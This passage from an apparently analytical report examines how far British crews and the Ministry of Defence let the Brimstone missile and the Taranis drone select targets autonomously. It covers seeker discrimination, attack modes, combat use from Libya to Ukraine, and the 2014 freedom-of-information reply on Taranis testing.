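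They concluded that radar could recognise targets reliably in benign conditions but "not in a realistic battlefield situation". Systems regularly classified 80 to 95 per cent of objects correctly in favourable tests, but the results were often little better than chance when vehicles were dug in, close together or partly hidden. These figures come from research on many radars, not from measurements of Brimstone, and some of that research tried to tell apart 20 or 30 types of vehicle, which is harder than telling a tank from a car. They are still a reason to be careful with claims like the one by Army Technology, a trade website, that the missile can target armoured vehicles and ignore houses and cars.

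### What "target discrimination" means

The ministry told auditors that the missile would be much better at "target discrimination" than the weapon it had once planned for 1991, according to the National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 1999* (2000). In radar engineering, discrimination means telling one kind of object from another, but the phrase is easy to misread because discrimination is also a legal idea, close to the principle of distinction.

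Alabaster and Lewis distinguish three levels: detecting that something is there, recognising its class (such as tanks), and identifying its exact type (such as the Soviet-designed T-72). The auditors described Brimstone's seeker as able to "categorise" targets, which is recognition. Think Defence goes further, saying the software can tell what type of tank it has found.

Even identifying a tank's model would not show whose it was. In trials in 2005, Brimstones attacked T-72s and American-designed M60s. Both Iran and Turkey, a NATO ally, operated the M60. A radar profile also cannot show that a crew has climbed out to surrender. The law protects soldiers who surrender, so a perfect match with a stored signature does not make an attack lawful.

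Alabaster and Lewis wrote that armed forces want to know a target's intent, which would require sensors that could read minds. A car might contain innocent civilians or a bomb, and if people could not define a legitimate target, it was unclear how to program the algorithm. They mentioned research on radars that detect vibration, which might show whether an engine is running and so hint at intent. This would be weak evidence, because people fleeing a battle also run their engines.

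Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the example of a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents, which have much the same radar signature. Neither is armoured, so the original seeker should have rejected both. But the RAF could not have made the missile target pickups without also endangering buses.

The BL755 cluster bomb, which Brimstone replaced, was worse in some respects. It scattered 147 bomblets over everything in its path, typically left six to nine of them unexploded, and did not classify targets. The pilot had to fly over the target and so had some chance of noticing that it was the wrong one, but had no way to spare a bus beside a tank. Brimstone is far more selective, though one of its modes does not require a person to look at the target.

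### Direct and indirect modes

In direct mode, the pilot uses the aircraft's sights to select a target before releasing the missile. In indirect mode, the crew cannot see the targets or their exact position. The crew gives the missile an area in which to search for a vehicle to attack. A reconnaissance aircraft may supply this area, which CSIS, an American think tank, calls a "kill box".

Lock-on before launch seems unlikely at any great distance, although direct mode sounds like it and the trade magazine Unmanned Systems Technology writes that an operator can lock Brimstone on to an individual target. Hoyle, reporting the missile's entry into service for Flight International, gave its range as more than 10 km. Alabaster and Lewis thought the seeker could detect a tank at about a fifth of that distance, and wrote that the missile locks on after launch. If so, a crew attacking from 8 km can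 give the missile the chosen tank's position, and the seeker then has to find a matching vehicle there.

The difference is small when the tank stands alone. If a similar vehicle is parked 50 m away, the missile might hit that one instead. This matters little if both belong to an enemy column, but it does matter if the second is a captured vehicle carrying prisoners. In direct mode a person chooses the object, but the missile attacks that object only if the software finds it again.

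### Limits set before launch

The crew controls an indirect attack mainly through the settings it gives the missile before release. Mulholland lists these as the target's latitude, longitude and altitude, the distances at which the search starts and stops, the self-destruct distance and the attack mode. Army Technology adds that the missile can accept targets only within a specified area.

| Setting | What the missile does | Risk that it reduces |
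|---|---|---|
| Start of search | Ignores all vehicles until it has passed a given point | Hitting friendly troops under its flight path |
| End of search | Stops looking beyond a given point | Hitting vehicles past the intended area |
| Acceptance area | Rejects matching objects outside set boundaries | Hitting vehicles off to the side |
| Target type | Attacks only objects that match chosen signatures | Hitting houses, cars and other unwanted objects |
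| Self-destruct distance | Destroys itself if it has found nothing | Flying on and landing somewhere unplanned |

After release, the missile drops or climbs to its cruising height and navigates by measuring its own movements. Alabaster and Lewis say the radar is on from the start because the missile uses it to follow the ground. Software therefore enforces the start-of-search limit. The radar can already detect friendly tanks as the missile passes over them, so their safety depends on that limit being set correctly.

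The crew's last decision was to release the missile. Nobody could intervene during the flight, which took about half a minute over 10 km at the speed of sound. Mulholland's briefing listed a data link among future improvements, which implies that the missile of 2005 could not receive an order to break off. Phalanx, by contrast, has an override, though there is seldom time to use it.

The settings restrict where the missile may attack and what class of object it may attack, but they are not based on who is inside the vehicle.

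### Keeping a salvo apart

A Tornado could carry 12 Brimstones, three on each of four launchers. If all 12 followed the same rule, they might all hit the first tank in the column. Mulholland describes three attack modes, two of which spread the missiles out.

In a column attack, the crew fires three or six missiles along the line of vehicles, and each engages a different one by number. The first missile might take the first vehicle it accepts, the second would skip that one and take the next, and so on. In an area attack, three to 12 missiles each calculate a different search area from the target position, their launcher's number and the order of release. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area, presumably to give the crew more than one chance to destroy an important target.

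Army Technology says that these methods "reduce the probability" of two missiles hitting the same vehicle. Counting can still fail, because it works only if every missile gets the same result. If the second missile mistakes a lorry at the head of the column for a tank and the first does not, the second missile's count is one ahead. It then takes the real first tank as its second target, and both missiles hit the same vehicle. Without a data link, the missiles probably could not compare their counts.

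Salvos also make it more important to know how many targets there are. If a crew fires six missiles at a column with only four tanks, the last two should find no target and destroy themselves. Each of those two searches the whole column, and it will destroy itself only if its seeker rejects everything else on the road.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that the seeker examines every vehicle in the search area once, accepting 90 per cent of the tanks and wrongly accepting 5 per cent of the other vehicles. These percentages are invented because the real ones are secret.

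With eight tanks and two other vehicles in the area, it would accept on average 7.2 tanks (90 per cent of eight) and 0.1 other vehicles (5 per cent of two), so about 1 per cent of the accepted objects would not be tanks. If there were 40 other vehicles, it would still accept 7.2 tanks but also two of the others, and that share would rise to 22 per cent. The table shows two worse cases.

| Vehicles in the search area | Tanks accepted | Others accepted | Share of accepted objects that are wrong |
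|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tanks, 2 others | 7.2 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 8 tanks, 40 others | 7.2 | 2.0 | 22% |
| 1 tank, 40 others | 0.9 | 2.0 | 69% |
| No tanks, 40 others | 0 | 2.0 | 100% |

The seeker is equally good in all four rows, and only the traffic differs. In the last row, where the reconnaissance was wrong or the tanks have left, there is an 87 per cent chance that the seeker accepts at least one of the 40 vehicles as a target.

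If engineers cut the seeker's rate of wrong acceptances from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of mistakes in the second row would fall from 22 per cent to about 5 per cent. The crew could get the same improvement without changing the seeker by choosing a search area with eight other vehicles in it instead of 40.

Control by setting parameters is therefore only as good as the crew's knowledge of the area, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 400 m during the missile's half-minute flight, which a crew can allow for. But if the reconnaissance report is ten minutes old, the vehicle may have moved 8 km, and refugees may have entered the area since.

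The example may make the missile look more reliable than it would be in a real attack, because it treats every mistake as independent. All the missiles in a salvo carry the same software, so if a particular kind of tanker lorry resembles a self-propelled gun, every missile that scans it from the same angle is likely to make the same mistake.

### What the trials measured

The RAF tested the missile in 2005. Mulholland reports 21 hits from 22 missiles in trials that covered all the attack modes, moving and stationary targets, and single shots and salvos. Think Defence reports 30 hits from 31 in tests that October at the China Lake range in California, where crews designated the targets with the aircraft's sights.

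These are good results, though from small numbers. A missile with a true hit rate of only 80 per cent would score at least 21 out of 22 about one time in twenty. More importantly, the results measure only the first of the two rates in the example, how often the missile hits a tank when one is present. Estimating the second rate would require many flights over civilian vehicles and a count of how many the seeker accepted as targets. Neither account mentions such a test, though the RAF or the manufacturer may have run one in a simulator or by flying the seeker on an aircraft.

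Brimstone entered service 42 months late. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2004* (2004) attributes 11 of those months to the risk that a missile might fall back into the aircraft after launch, six to testing changes to the autopilot software, 24 to the Tornado programme, and one to price negotiations. It attributes none to the seeker's ability to tell vehicles apart. The seeker may have worked well from the start, or nobody may have set a limit on how often it could accept the wrong target.

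### A valid target or the nominated one

British engineers were already working on the problem when Brimstone entered service. In May 2005, Britton, Manchanda and Salmond of the defence technology company QinetiQ presented a method that the ministry had paid for at a NATO workshop in Germany. Their paper, *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, predicted that rules of engagement would change the seeker's task from engaging "a valid target" to engaging "the nominated target". A seeker built for a war of massed armour could engage any tank, but in the conflicts the researchers now expected, the missile would have to hit the particular vehicle that somebody had chosen, perhaps with civilian objects around it.

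Their method starts with a "target object map", a list of the objects that a reconnaissance radar has found in the area. The map records each object's position and features such as its size, along with the estimated uncertainty of each measurement. Someone marks one object as the target and can mark others that the missile must avoid. The missile receives the map before launch or in flight, and its seeker makes a second map on arrival. Software then compares every object in one map with every object in the other, calculates the probability that each pair is the same object, and the missile attacks the object in its own map that is most likely to be the target.

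The gain comes from looking at all the objects together. A conventional seeker, they explained, considers each detection separately, so it may have no basis for choosing between two similar vehicles side by side. A seeker with the map can work out that the target is the vehicle nearer the trees, with a larger one behind it. In their demonstration, the software picked out an SA-8 air-defence vehicle from a group that included a T-72 tank and a Scud missile launcher. The radar was an experimental 35 GHz one, so the result is limited evidence of how Brimstone itself would have performed.

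The software also gives a confidence level for the match, which Britton and colleagues suggested rules of engagement could use. A commander might, for example, forbid an attack below 95 per cent. This threshold would still be set in advance, but it would address the danger more directly than a boundary on a map does, because the missile would not attack when the scene did not look as expected.

The method requires someone to first get a radar image of the target and its surroundings. If the target is moving, the missile also needs an update in flight, sent late enough that the target doesn't leave the area the seeker can search, but early enough to arrive before the missile flies past. The match is less reliable when objects appear in only one of the maps, which is common on busy roads. Even when the match is correct, the legal question remains with whoever nominated the target, which seems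 appropriate.

Alabaster and Lewis, speaking at the same workshop, doubted that better recognition would be enough. They said machine identification might count as the positive identification that some rules of engagement require, but it was unclear whether the operator or the algorithm's designer would be responsible for errors. In their view, the only legitimate reason to trust a machine with a life-and-death decision was confidence that it was more reliable than a human operator. They thought even perfect automatic identification would solve the existing problems over rules of engagement but create new ones. They preferred software that helps a person decide.

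Britton and colleagues' method was better for a crew that cannot safely get close enough to see the target, because it lets a person choose the object even when the missile has to find it. But it depended on a data link and a supply of fresh images that the Brimstone of 2005 did not have. The manufacturer, MBDA, also kept the original fire-and-forget mode, which its *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists alongside the two modes that use a laser.

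## Brimstone in combat: how far crews let it choose, 2008 to the present

The RAF brought Brimstone into service in March 2005 but did not fire one in combat until June 2009, although it was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan throughout. Its enemies there were insurgents who had no tanks and lived among civilians. The rules of engagement required a person to identify the target and, according to Defense Media Network, to watch it until impact. Crews could not follow these rules with a missile that might attack a vehicle they had never seen.

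### A laser for the operator

Think Defence reports that the manufacturer suggested a laser-guided Brimstone in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up. It bought Maverick as an interim anti-tank missile instead, but Maverick has a very large warhead. In 2007 the RAF asked for a small weapon that kept a person in the loop. It did so through an urgent operational requirement, the ministry's fast route for buying equipment needed in a current war.

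In June 2008, Hoyle reported the first official confirmation, from the head of the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy. Hoyle wrote that the original missile had "posed a challenge to military planners" since it entered service, because of its radar seeker and fire-and-forget design. Engineers refitted existing missiles with a seeker that combined radar and laser guidance. Think Defence puts the development cost at about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original missile, and the cost of each conversion at £35,000 to £45,000. A Tornado flew the first operational sortie with the new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, over Iraq on 18 December 2008.

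The aircraft's crew, another aircraft or a soldier on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile's seeker steers towards the reflection. Whoever aims the laser chooses the target and can change it while the missile is in flight. If a bus pulls up beside the target, they can move the laser spot onto empty ground and the missile should follow.

A Brimstone operator also has time to divert the missile. A shot from 10 km takes about half a minute, whereas a Phalanx operator has only a few seconds in all. Assuming a modest 5 g turn, Brimstone can still move about 100 m sideways in its last two seconds, or 25 m in its last one.

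The laser also widened the range of targets. The original seeker looked for armoured vehicles and rejected everything else. Flight Lieutenant James Heeps, who flew on that first sortie, said the new missile could engage any likely target, including people, buildings and fast-moving vehicles. The aviation writer Jon Lake reports in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* that crews in Afghanistan used it against moving motorcycles and individual Taliban fighters in cover. The RAF therefore had two reasons for the upgrade, the rules of engagement and the lack of tanks for the original missile to attack.

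### The three modes

Lake reports that the crew can select every guidance option from the cockpit. The manufacturer's current data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), lists three.

Laser-only mode is for static targets that reflect little or no radar, such as bunkers. A person chooses the target and controls that choice until impact.

The combined mode uses laser and radar together against fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings. A person still marks the vehicle with the laser, and the radar presumably helps the missile track it if the laser spot slips off. MBDA does not publish what the missile does if the laser and radar indicate different targets. If it always follows the laser, the operator can divert it until the last second or two by moving the spot. If the radar can track the vehicle alone once the laser has marked it, the operator has still chosen the target but may no longer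 be able to divert the missile.

Fire-and-forget mode works as it did in the original version. Several missiles can attack several targets at once, and after release, software chooses which vehicles to hit.

An earlier data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017), also advertised an "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The 2023 sheet omits the line, but MBDA's product page *Precision Attack Weapon* has nearly the same one, so the omission probably means little. With this wording, MBDA sells human control as a feature for customers whose rules require it and leaves customers with looser rules free to do without it.

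### Afghanistan and Libya

By April 2011 the RAF had fired about 110 Brimstones in combat, some 60 of them in the first month over Libya, which leaves about 50 for Afghanistan. The evidence for how crews guided them is a Ministry of Defence statement of 16 September 2011, *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, which says that until that week crews in both countries had fired the missile "individually, using laser guidance". The ministry was announcing something new and had a motive to stress the contrast, but no public account contradicts it. For the remaining three years of British combat in Afghanistan, the evidence is indirect, namely that the enemy still had no tanks.

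Libya was different because Muammar Gaddafi's army had plenty of armour. Think Defence dates the first use of the dual-mode missile there to 26 March 2011. An early ministry report, *Brimstone missiles destroy armoured vehicles in Libya*, recorded three armoured vehicles destroyed at Misurata and three at Ajdabiya. On 2 July a single missile destroyed a T-55 tank sheltering in an alleyway without damaging the buildings on either side. Defense Media Network puts the campaign total at more than 120 missiles, with a reported success rate of 98 per cent. MBDA gave a similar figure in a 2011 statement carried by the trade website Army Recognition, and said crews had used the missile "in line with restrictive Rules of Engagement". Neither account defines success, and because a person had picked each target, the figure does not measure how well the software picks targets.

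The exception came at dawn on 15 September, near Sebha, a desert town about 640 km south of Tripoli. NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles, and two Tornados attacked it with the original radar-only missile, which the RAF had never fired in combat before. Lake says the first aircraft fired six missiles, the second fired all 12 of its missiles, and the first then fired six more, for a total of 24. The ministry said "some two-dozen", and an account quoted by Think Defence gives 22. All three accounts describe the crews firing in salvos, and the ministry said the radar guided each missile to a separate target.

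So on at least one occasion British crews let the missile select its own targets. The conditions, massed armour in open country, were close to those for which the RAF had ordered it. The ministry said that Gaddafi's troops at Sebha had reportedly been shelling civilians, so there were civilians in the area, but it did not say how far they were from the vehicles. A shortage of dual-mode missiles may also have influenced the decision. Think Defence quotes a study by RAND, an American research institute, which found that stocks had at one point fallen to single figures. The RAF had plenty of the original missiles.

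Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, about a third as many as the missiles fired. In the 2005 trials nearly every missile had hit. The ministry argued that the small warhead had probably destroyed or badly damaged more vehicles without setting them alight, which is plausible because a shaped charge makes a narrow hole. Other missiles may have hit the same vehicle, or found no target and self-destructed. Some may have hit something other than a military vehicle, though no account suggests it. The ministry said a full damage assessment was under way. Without it, the only documented British use of the autonomous mode in combat is poor evidence of how well the seeker works.

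### Iraq and Syria

The RAF fired 230 Brimstones at Islamic State between November 2014 and 16 September 2016, according to a parliamentary answer quoted by Think Defence. The missiles cost about £18.7 million in total, or £81,000 each. In February 2019 a Typhoon fired a Brimstone in combat for the first time, at a boat on the Euphrates.

The best source on which mode crews used is *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016), from the trade magazine Unmanned Systems Technology. It reports that the rules of engagement required visual identification of the target and lock-on before launch. These rules excluded the missile's "rudimentary autonomy" and meant that crews would use laser homing, with a person in control from target selection to impact. The article infers what crews did from the rules. Its account fits the pattern in Afghanistan and most of Libya, but no official count of firings by mode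 is public.

The RAF meanwhile kept the radar-only mode working. In February 2016 its test squadron fired 11 improved Brimstone 2 missiles at the China Lake range in California. A company spokesperson quoted by Think Defence said the trials included salvos and firings guided by radar alone.

### Ukraine

In April 2022 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, said Britain was looking at mounting Brimstones on the back of trucks for Ukraine, which had no aircraft able to carry them. Reports of their use appeared in May, followed by video of a truck firing from what looked like a three-missile launcher and frame built for trials. A written answer in July confirmed that Britain had supplied Brimstone and its maritime version, and deliveries of Brimstone 2 became public that autumn. In July 2023 the press speculated about purpose-built Wolfram launch vehicles, which Think Defence describes as unconfirmed.

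Brimstone is often called the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war in Ukraine. The remark comes from a Telegraph article that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, excerpts on its website as *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*. The newspaper attributes the judgement to Justin Bronk, RUSI's air-power specialist, but paraphrases him. It quotes him directly only as saying that the missiles "go and find and kill tanks", or other vehicles, in the "target grid" they have been given. He was describing what the missile can do, and did not say that Ukrainian crews had used it that way.

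Bronk also said that the missiles communicate with each other to avoid attacking the same target. That conflicts with Mulholland's account of the original version, which had no data link and relied on counting. An outside observer would not be able to tell which method the missiles used.

Whether Ukraine used the autonomous mode depends largely on which missiles it received. According to the article, experts believed Britain had sent "Brimstone One", the first variant. If that means the radar-only missile, crews had no laser mode to choose, and every guided shot was autonomous. They could still have aimed at the position of a tank that a drone had found, but the seeker would have had to find the tank again. If the missiles were dual-mode, crews could have used either laser guidance or the autonomous mode. A crew in a truck several kilometres from the front cannot see the target, but a soldier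 or drone nearer to it could point the laser, and the 2016 trials in California had included shots with a laser on the ground. Fire-and-forget would be simpler and would expose nobody. It seems likely that Ukraine has used it, but there is no public record of which mode crews used in any particular strike.

British policy barely covers this. The 2022 standard governs weapons that Britain develops or uses, and Ukrainian commanders write their own rules of engagement. The law of armed conflict binds them as it binds the RAF. Britain also has duties as a supplier. The Arms Trade Treaty, for example, forbids a transfer if the government knows that the recipient would use the weapons to attack civilians, but that test concerns the recipient's conduct rather than which mode a crew selects. Britain could have disabled fire-and-forget in dual-mode missiles before sending them, or set conditions on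 its use, but it has not said that it did either.

The ministry counts human involvement over a weapon's whole life, but when it gives the weapon away, it controls only the early stages, such as design and testing, and perhaps training. The recipient controls the stages closest to the attack. A government that relies on its own rules of engagement to restrain a missile loses that restraint when it gives the missile away. This problem will remain after the war, since Spain and Germany have also chosen Brimstone for their Typhoons.

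### Brimstone 3

The newest version makes the choice of mode easier still. In March 2018 the ministry signed a £400 million contract for new missiles with more memory and processing power, which MBDA said would enable "all of Brimstone's functionalities". The defence publisher Janes reports that they keep Brimstone 2's combined seeker and have a battery that lasts 30 per cent longer, adding more than 20 per cent to the range. In April 2020 the ministry ordered a £197 million software upgrade. *Next steps for BRIMSTONE 3, SPEAR 3 and SEA VENOM* (Molinelli, 2025) explains that the upgrade puts every engagement mode developed so far into one type of missile. Jets, drones and ground launchers could then draw on the same stock.

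After the upgrade, the crew can select the mode in flight, so the RAF will no longer need to load a different missile, as it had to for Sebha.

Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft that crews fly from RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire, is due to get Brimstone 3 first. Trials ended in the United States in June 2026 and in Britain in August, UK Defence Journal reported. In October the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that operational clearances were in place (Allison, *Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone*, 2026). The RAF's Typhoons, which carry Brimstone 2, are now due to get the new missile in 2027 because a change in operational priorities put Protector first, Pollard said (Libertad Digital, *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración del nuevo misil Brimstone 3*, 2026). In 2021 the army chose an American missile over Brimstone for its Apache helicopters, but Molinelli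 expects it to adopt a ground-launched version of Brimstone.

The ground launcher is more likely than the Protector drone to bring fire-and-forget back into use. Protector can circle over a target while its crew watches and holds the laser on it. The army wants to hit armoured vehicles 10 km or more away, often out of the launcher crew's sight. Someone else would then have to hold the laser on them from dangerously close to the enemy, and in a large battle there might not be enough people to do it.

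### Rules or design

British crews have mostly not let Brimstone choose its own targets, mainly, it seems, because of the rules they were under. The missile has always been able to do so. Think Defence says of successive versions that "none has been removed", and the ministry recently paid for software to put the ability in every new missile. A change of orders could therefore end the restraint without new hardware.

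In Afghanistan, crews would probably have used the laser whatever their orders, because a seeker that looks for tanks is useless against a man on a motorcycle. Libya is a better test of whether the rules mattered, because the RAF was attacking armour there from the first weeks. If a shortage of tanks had been the reason for not using the radar-only missile, the RAF should have used it in March. It waited almost six months, then used it against massed vehicles in the desert. The most likely explanation is that commanders would not risk it while the tanks were in towns. Rules and caution were therefore the main reason for holding the missile back in the one campaign where the two explanations can be separated, although a single campaign is thin evidence.

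Design did matter in another way, because the original missile gave crews no means of obeying a rule that a person must follow the target to impact. Laser guidance gave them one, but engineers kept the autonomous mode and went on improving it. MBDA reported a sea trial in which missiles in autonomous mode, fired with one press of a button, destroyed three boats inside a kill box and left nearby neutral vessels undamaged. Public accounts of the 2005 trials don't describe a test like this with bystanders present, but the sea trial was far too small to show how often the seeker would make a mistake.

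Software can change which targets Brimstone attacks as well as its mode. Soon after the missile entered service, engineers added boats to its target library, and they could presumably add lorries or pickups in the same way. The seeker does not attack such vehicles, which protects civilians, but that protection depends on a software setting.

The ministry can reasonably argue that choosing the mode is itself human control. A crew that uses the laser in a town and fire-and-forget against a tank column in the desert is matching the degree of human involvement to the circumstances, as the 2022 standard requires. Without the autonomous mode, the crews at Sebha would have had to guide their missiles by laser, and so stay near the enemy's air defences for longer. On this view, the record is a success for human judgement because crews had the function for years and used it only once.

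The reply holds for a crew that has a choice, knows the ground and has time to think, but it is weaker when any of these is missing. A Ukrainian crew with radar-only missiles had no mode to choose. An RAF crew that selects fire-and-forget may be relying on old reconnaissance. How carefully a crew chooses also depends on its orders. The government would be most tempted to relax those orders in a war against a large armoured force, when so many missiles would be in the air that there would be the least time to check what each had hit.

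### The five questions, by mode

| Question | Laser only | Laser and radar | Fire-and-forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the particular object? | The person who points the laser | The person who points the laser, with radar helping the missile to stay on the object | Software, from the vehicles it finds in the search area |
| When does the last human decision fall? | A second or two before impact | The same, unless the radar can hold the target without the laser | At release, up to half a minute or more before impact |
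| What limits of area, time and target type apply? | The laser must stay on the object. It can be of any type | The same, but the object must reflect radar | The search area, the self-destruct distance and the stored target types |
| Can anybody stop the attack? | Yes, by moving the laser spot, if there is safe ground nearby | Probably, but MBDA does not publish enough to be sure | No public account describes a way to do so after release |
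| What mistake could the machine make that a person might have caught? | Few, since a person is watching. The commoner danger is that she misjudges what she sees | The radar might drift to a similar vehicle close by | It might accept a civilian vehicle, a captured one or one whose crew is surrendering |

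## Taranis: the target-selection tests that were not run, 2006 to 2016

While RAF crews mostly chose not to let Brimstone find its own targets, the Ministry of Defence was paying for Taranis, a jet drone that could search for targets. BAE Systems built a single demonstrator, about the size of a Hawk training jet, and flew it over the Australian desert between 2013 and 2015. In 2014 the ministry disclosed that nobody had tested whether Taranis could select a target by itself, even in a laboratory, because that was against policy. In 2011, at Sebha, the RAF had let about two dozen Brimstones select their own targets in combat.

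### From contract to flight trials

The ministry signed the contract in December 2006 to get evidence that would help it decide how many of its future fast jets should have pilots. *Smiths Aerospace teams with BAE Systems to develop £124 million unmanned air* (2006), publicity from Smiths Group, one of the partners, describes plans to build the drone around "a fully autonomous intelligent system". BAE led the project and shared the work on autonomy with QinetiQ. Rolls-Royce supplied the engine, and Smiths Aerospace, later part of GE Aviation, supplied the electrical power.

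The first flight, due in 2010, took place on 10 August 2013 and lasted 15 minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft*. Aviation Week's *Taranis…Out of the Black* recounts that the ministry kept the flight secret for months, then accidentally disclosed it in evidence to a defence committee. A second series of flights followed that winter, with the drone in its full stealth configuration. Almost nothing is public about the third series, in 2015, and even its date is uncertain. The trade press reported that it finished in August, but 50SKYSHADES's *Taranis to enter third testing phase* (2015) carried a report in October that it was still to come.

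The cost of Taranis rose from £124 million to £185 million by early 2014 and to more than £200 million by 2016. FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer will spearhead UK industry effort in flying 8t combat demonstrator* reported that the ministry was originally to pay 76 per cent, which comes to about £94 million. *Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018), a report for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, cites a freedom-of-information reply to show that the ministry and the companies ended up paying half each, or about £100 million. If both figures are right, the companies absorbed nearly all the increase, and their contribution more than tripled. They presumably hoped to sell something based on the drone.

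### What the drone did over Woomera

The fullest account comes from a talk three BAE staff gave to the Royal Aeronautical Society, which the trade publication AIN reported in *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016). Taranis had three flight modes. In automatic mode it followed a list of waypoints, each with instructions such as speed, height and how tightly to turn. The second test flight had 47 waypoints. Manual mode was a backup for bringing the drone home if something went wrong. The team never needed it, but switched it on for 90 seconds to check that it worked.

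In autonomous mode the drone plotted its own path inside a box of airspace while its sensor searched for objects such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. The test team would insert a "pop-up" threat, such as an anti-aircraft missile site, to see whether the drone steered round it. When the sensor found an object that matched preset criteria, the drone sent an image to the mission commander in the ground station and attacked only if the commander approved.

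The second series included a whole mission of this kind. BAE's engineering director, Chris Garside, outlined it in AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* (2014). The table combines his list with the later account.

| Stage | What the drone did | What people did | Flown or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, take-off and transit | Followed the programmed route | Wrote the route and monitored the flight | Flown |
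| Search | Planned its own path and compared objects with the criteria | Set the boundaries and the criteria | Flown, against some simulated threats |
| Report | Worked out the object's position and sent an image | Examined the image | Flown |
| Authority | Asked for approval | Approved or refused | Practised, with no weapon at stake |
| Attack | Generated an attack profile and flew it | Authorised the simulated release | Approach flown, weapon simulated |
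| Assessment | Assessed the damage, then attacked again or resumed the search | Authorised any second attack | Practised, with no real damage to assess |
| Return | Flew back, landed and taxied | Monitored the flight | Flown |

Taranis carried no weapons in these trials. The ministry had planned an "emulated weapon release" from the start. Owen, who attended the official briefing in February 2014 for The Independent, reported that the drone had no functioning weapons bay (Owen, in *The Few become none*). AIN understood that no weapons drop was planned. The makers of Neuron, a similar European drone, were preparing to drop a weapon in Sweden.

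The sensors may also have been stand-ins for those of an operational aircraft, since FlightGlobal's *Taranis goes fully stealthy* reports that the drone detected its target with "representative sensors". No public account gives the number of objects the drone examined or how often it matched the wrong one. The engineers aimed to lose the aircraft no more than once in a million flight hours, but they have not published an equivalent limit for identification errors, such as mistaking a lorry for a missile launcher.

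The accounts also differ on what the commander approved. In FlightGlobal's version, the drone generated an attack profile and an operator approved it. In the 2016 account, the commander approved the target first and the drone then worked out how to attack it. The first arrangement gives a person more control, because a commander who sees the planned approach may notice that attacking a legitimate target would endanger the houses behind it.

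The Taranis commander was better placed to judge a target than a Phalanx operator in manual mode, who approves a radar track in a few seconds. An image lets a person check the software's classification independently. The commander also had help in the ground station, where AIN lists a pilot, two systems and sensor operators, a flight test engineer, a range safety officer and five technical specialists. An operational crew would be much smaller.

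### Human control and "full autonomy"

Official publicity for Taranis promised human control and advertised autonomy, often on the same page. The Ministry of Defence's *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view*, issued at the unveiling in July 2010, discussed developing the first "autonomous, stealth" combat drone, able to hit targets on another continent. It added that if such drones entered service, they would be "under the control of highly trained military crews on the ground". BAE Systems' *First flights of UK-built Taranis unmanned aircraft surpass all expectations* (2014) described a system "under the control of a human operator" and credited BAE and QinetiQ with its "full autonomy elements". According to Burt, Lord Drayson, the minister who announced the contract, said Taranis would have "almost no need for operator input".

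These descriptions are compatible if the drone flew and searched autonomously while a person controlled the attack. BAE Systems' *Taranis*, a leaflet from before the flights, describes this division. The drone finds a target, and the mission commander verifies it and authorises the simulated release. But praising "full autonomy" in publicity without specifying which functions were autonomous was bound to produce alarming headlines.

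Owen wrote in the press that the designers boasted of a drone that could search for and destroy targets without human intervention. He named no designer, and no account of the trials supports the claim. In the same article, Air Vice-Marshal Sue Gray said that although the aircraft could "fly itself", it would "not be used in that way". A BAE spokesperson said people could program such aircraft "however they wanted", though a controller would watch at all times and could force a landing. Both may well have been right, since Gray was promising how the aircraft would be used and the spokesperson was describing what such aircraft could do. If so, keeping Gray's promise would depend on how the aircraft was programmed.

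At a BAE briefing in June 2016, the programme manager, Clive Marrison, said it was "highly likely" that rules of engagement would still require a person to decide on targets, but that the rules "could change". Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting* quotes The Times as reporting that the company was working on the basis that an autonomous strike capability might one day be required. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2016) repeated its usual assurance about fully autonomous weapons and said that human control of British weapons was "an absolute guarantee" of oversight. It did not address the claim that the company was preparing for a change in the rules.

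### The reply of 1 December 2014

The most useful document on Taranis is a one-page reply to a Freedom of Information request. In November 2014 the requester asked whether the tests had covered "the autonomous detection, selection or engagement of targets". The Ministry of Defence (2014) replied that "automatic detection of potential targets" had been tested in flight and in the laboratory, but that autonomous selection and engagement had not been tested, "as these would contravene MOD policy".

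The enquirer had called all three functions "autonomous". The ministry called the one it had tested "automatic" and kept "autonomous" for the two it had not tested. It also described targets as "potential", which suggests that an object became a target only when a person accepted it. It referred the enquirer to its 2011 doctrine on unmanned aircraft for its policy on developing or using autonomous weapons.

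The difference between detection and selection was smaller than it sounds. A drone that compares objects with preset criteria and sends its commander an image of a match has discarded everything that did not match. In the terms used for Phalanx, it has done the classifying and some of the selecting. The commander could reject a match but would not see the objects the drone had discarded unless someone was also watching the sensor. The ministry seems to have used "selection" to mean the final choice to attack a particular object, which a person still made.

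Taranis already flew the stages before and after the commander's approval itself, so making it select its own targets would have mainly meant removing the approval step. The change to the software would have been small, but its target matching would have had to be much more reliable. A commander checking each image can reject a false match in a few seconds, whereas without that check the aircraft could destroy a bus. Showing that the software was reliable enough to work without the check would have required a great deal of testing.

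The team could have collected some of that evidence within the policy by recording each match and the commander's verdict on it. The share of refusals would have shown how often the software would have been wrong by itself. No public source indicates whether the team did this.

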